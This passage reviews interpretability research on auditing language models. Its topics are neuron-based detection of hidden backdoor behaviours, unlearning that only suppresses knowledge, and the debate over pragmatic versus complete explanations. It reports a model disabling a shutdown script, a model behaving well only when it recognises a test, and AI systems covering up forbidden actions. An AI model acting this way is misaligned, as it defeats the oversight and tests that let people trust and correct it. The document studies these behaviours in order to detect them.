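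*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. On an automated test in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents did better with these descriptions than without them, and could succeed even without the model's training data. The method's training rewards descriptions from which the second model can rebuild the activation, but it doesn't directly reward faithful ones. So when Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings with independent techniques.

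Shone and Dunlap tried the same kind of audit with single neurons. They compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model, one that had received extra training, with the same neuron in the original. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) gives the results in an article about the study. The test used 68 adapters, of which 58 gave a model some hidden behaviour and 10 were clean. The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, and it examined each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools:

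| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Also pushing the model along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Also neuron readings | 75% |

The gain from neurons is the rise from 61% to 75%, since the auditor already had some access to the model's internals at 61%. These percentages exclude the ten clean models, so they don't measure how often the auditor would accuse a harmless one. The method also needs the model from before fine-tuning, which an outside auditor may not have.

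In one case, the fine-tuned model brought up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the auditor's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times. An auditor who could only read outputs would have had to guess the year.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

Explaining a network's internals takes work, so it is reasonable to compare explanations with simpler methods that might do the same job. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from such a comparison for sparse autoencoders. The task was to recognise harmful requests to a chatbot, and the simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies a model's activations by weights learned from labelled examples and adds up the results.

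Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar kinds of request better than a probe. A probe can use any accidental pattern in thousands of activations, while a feature for harmful intent should mean the same thing in every context. The prediction was mostly false, and results were similarly poor on other tasks, such as making a model forget things. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, partly on reducing their reconstruction error, and concluded that it could not say how useful a smaller error was. It then gave work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

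The DeepMind team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs inside a model of whether it has learned about a particular person or place. A probe can't do this because somebody must first label examples of what it should detect. The team thinks researchers who already know what they want to study do better to collect examples of it.

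Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without new training or labels. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to a model's activations steered the model about as well as trained methods did. A safety team that needs a detector quickly might therefore start with neurons and switch to a trained classifier once it has enough labelled examples.

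Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. The DeepMind team investigated cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was solving a series of maths problems and disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, although its behaviour might have suggested that it was protecting itself. When they added an instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

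But this kind of evidence is getting weaker. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A comparison that favours reading a 2025 model's written reasoning may come out differently for a model that writes down less of its reasoning.

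Outputs had already misled Anthropic's researchers in one case. Its alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The explanation consisted of one labelled direction, yet it changed the conclusion of a safety test. The direction came from simple steering methods, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

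### Knowledge that only looked deleted

Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning, and then test it. Shone and Dunlap tested unlearned models on WMDP-cyber, which has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. In the usual test, the model picks A, B, C or D. According to ifeng, some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, about what guessing would give.

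The researchers also removed the letters and compared how much probability each model gave to the text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 unlearned models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

Examining the neurons helped to show how models can score lower on exams after unlearning but still retain the answers. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the model's calculations. The unlearning methods with the most convincing exam results apparently worked this way. In other models, the right answer seems to form in the middle layers, and the last layers suppress it. Unlearning had made certain neurons that are active on all kinds of text 3 to 50 times as strong, and hundreds of times as strong with one method.

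Two experiments then recovered suppressed answers. In several of the models, restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of these answers rank first again, but the restored neurons could have carried the knowledge back in with them. The other experiment avoids this problem. With two of the unlearning methods, questions about cybersecurity shifted the model's activations in one overall direction. When the researchers removed only that direction, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction could hardly contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so most of them must still have been in the weights.

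People can discover that a model retains knowledge it was supposed to forget without looking inside it. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten something, but reworded questions and strategic prompts suggested that it had not. Even the test without letters uses only the model's outputs. Examining the neurons helps explain how each method hides the knowledge, which a developer would need to know to design a method that removes it.

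Removing a fact from a model is difficult because facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap tested 18 facts, and for 15 of them they had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons before the model lost the fact. When they interfered with the neurons behind the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model's answer changed to Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. A developer who checked only that the right answer was gone might miss the confident wrong answer that replaced it.

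### Inputs that nobody tested

Researchers usually test an explanation on ordinary text, but harm may come from unusual text. In November 2026, testingthewaters raised this objection to Goodfire's work on neurons. People took up this research largely because language models do unexpected and sometimes harmful things in new situations, so an explanation should help people predict what a model will do in those situations too. A simple test is whether people learn more about the model's behaviour from the explanation than from reading the prompt.

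testingthewaters lists the kinds of text that such a test should include: patterns that the model has never seen and must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, the instructions and constitutions that developers emphasise in training, and prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Nobody has yet reported how well Goodfire's neuron descriptions do on these.

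A larger sample of ordinary text can still miss a rare harmful behaviour. If one passage in 100 million triggers the behaviour, a random sample of 10 million passages has about a 10% chance of containing a trigger. Even if it did contain one, that passage would barely change an average score.

The DeepMind team describes the same danger in its own approach. A lie detector could score perfectly on a test in which models write "I should lie now" and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. A model that recognises tests, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, may also treat every test as a special case, and the sample would then leave out ordinary use.

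Tigges and colleagues have a partial reply. Their agents wrote passages to activate neurons as strongly as possible, and the descriptions held for some passages that produced stronger activations than any text in a large collection. The descriptions are also most precise for strong activations, so an unusual input that works by activating a few neurons very strongly should be one of the easier ones to explain. But the passages were extreme only in how strongly they activated neurons, and an attack that worked through many weak activations would rely on the activity that the descriptions cover worst.

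The audit that found the behaviour set for 2027 is a better reply, since the auditor never saw the input that mattered. It worked because fine-tuning had changed neurons whose functions were already recognisable, and the auditor could compare them with the original model. If a harmful behaviour arose during the main training, there would be no earlier version to compare. When Astra was given a clean and a poisoned language model, it could often pick out the poisoned one but never found the trigger.

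Proofs like those of Gross and colleagues would settle the matter because they hold for every input, but so far they exist only for networks small enough to test on every input.

### A complete account or a useful one

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) allows two standards for understanding a network: being able to predict its behaviour even on arbitrary inputs, or knowing enough about it to achieve some practical goal. Several leading researchers have since moved towards the practical standard.

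In his introduction to a September 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead". Nanda saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Three months later, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team would instead choose a safety problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The paper also advises researchers who are exploring freely to check after about two weeks whether a direction shows promise.

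They argue mainly that the field's successes so far have come from very incomplete explanations. They also argue that, without a task that an explanation could fail at, researchers can deceive themselves by spending months improving a number, such as reconstruction error, that may not measure understanding. They add that a task such as finding a hidden objective can itself require understanding, as can making a surprising, testable prediction. They don't rule out that the ambitious goal could succeed with more time, and they disagree among themselves about how much of the field should pursue it.

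Critics think the practical standard will displace the work that leads to real understanding. One commenter on the post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 blog post, argues that interpretability research requires extra resources and competes with methods that never look inside the model, so only the work that wins on the chosen metric survives. It cites natural language autoencoders as an example of work that falls short of both understanding and practical usefulness. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and the model that writes the descriptions may make things up.

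Those descriptions do have the limits raised in that criticism, but they can still be useful. An auditor can treat a doubtful description as a lead and confirm it by other means, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. Even leads that are wrong half the time can greatly reduce how much an auditor has to search.

Anthropic's team, long the best-known advocate of full understanding, has since changed its focus too. In an update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that the team used to aim to break networks down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Another is that written reasoning has become less useful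 as evidence.

Cammarata draws nearly the opposite lesson in his essay on neurons. If neurons are mostly readable as they stand, researchers no longer have to train a second model first, and AI agents can run far more experiments on the network itself than people ever could. In that case, the ambitious programme stalled because it chose the wrong parts to study, and its record up to 2025 is a poor guide to its prospects. The speed at which agents now describe neurons gives his argument some support. But larger models still use more neurons for each token, and even if every neuron were correctly labelled, researchers would still have to explain how neurons work in combination.

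How complete an explanation has to be depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. An auditor can show that a model has a hidden objective with one good lead and a way to confirm it, while ignoring nearly all of the network. Showing that the model has no hidden objective is harder, because the auditor has to know that nothing in the ignored part would matter on any input the model might receive. Partial explanations have helped show that a model has a hidden objective several times since 2025, but nobody has yet shown that a large language model has none.
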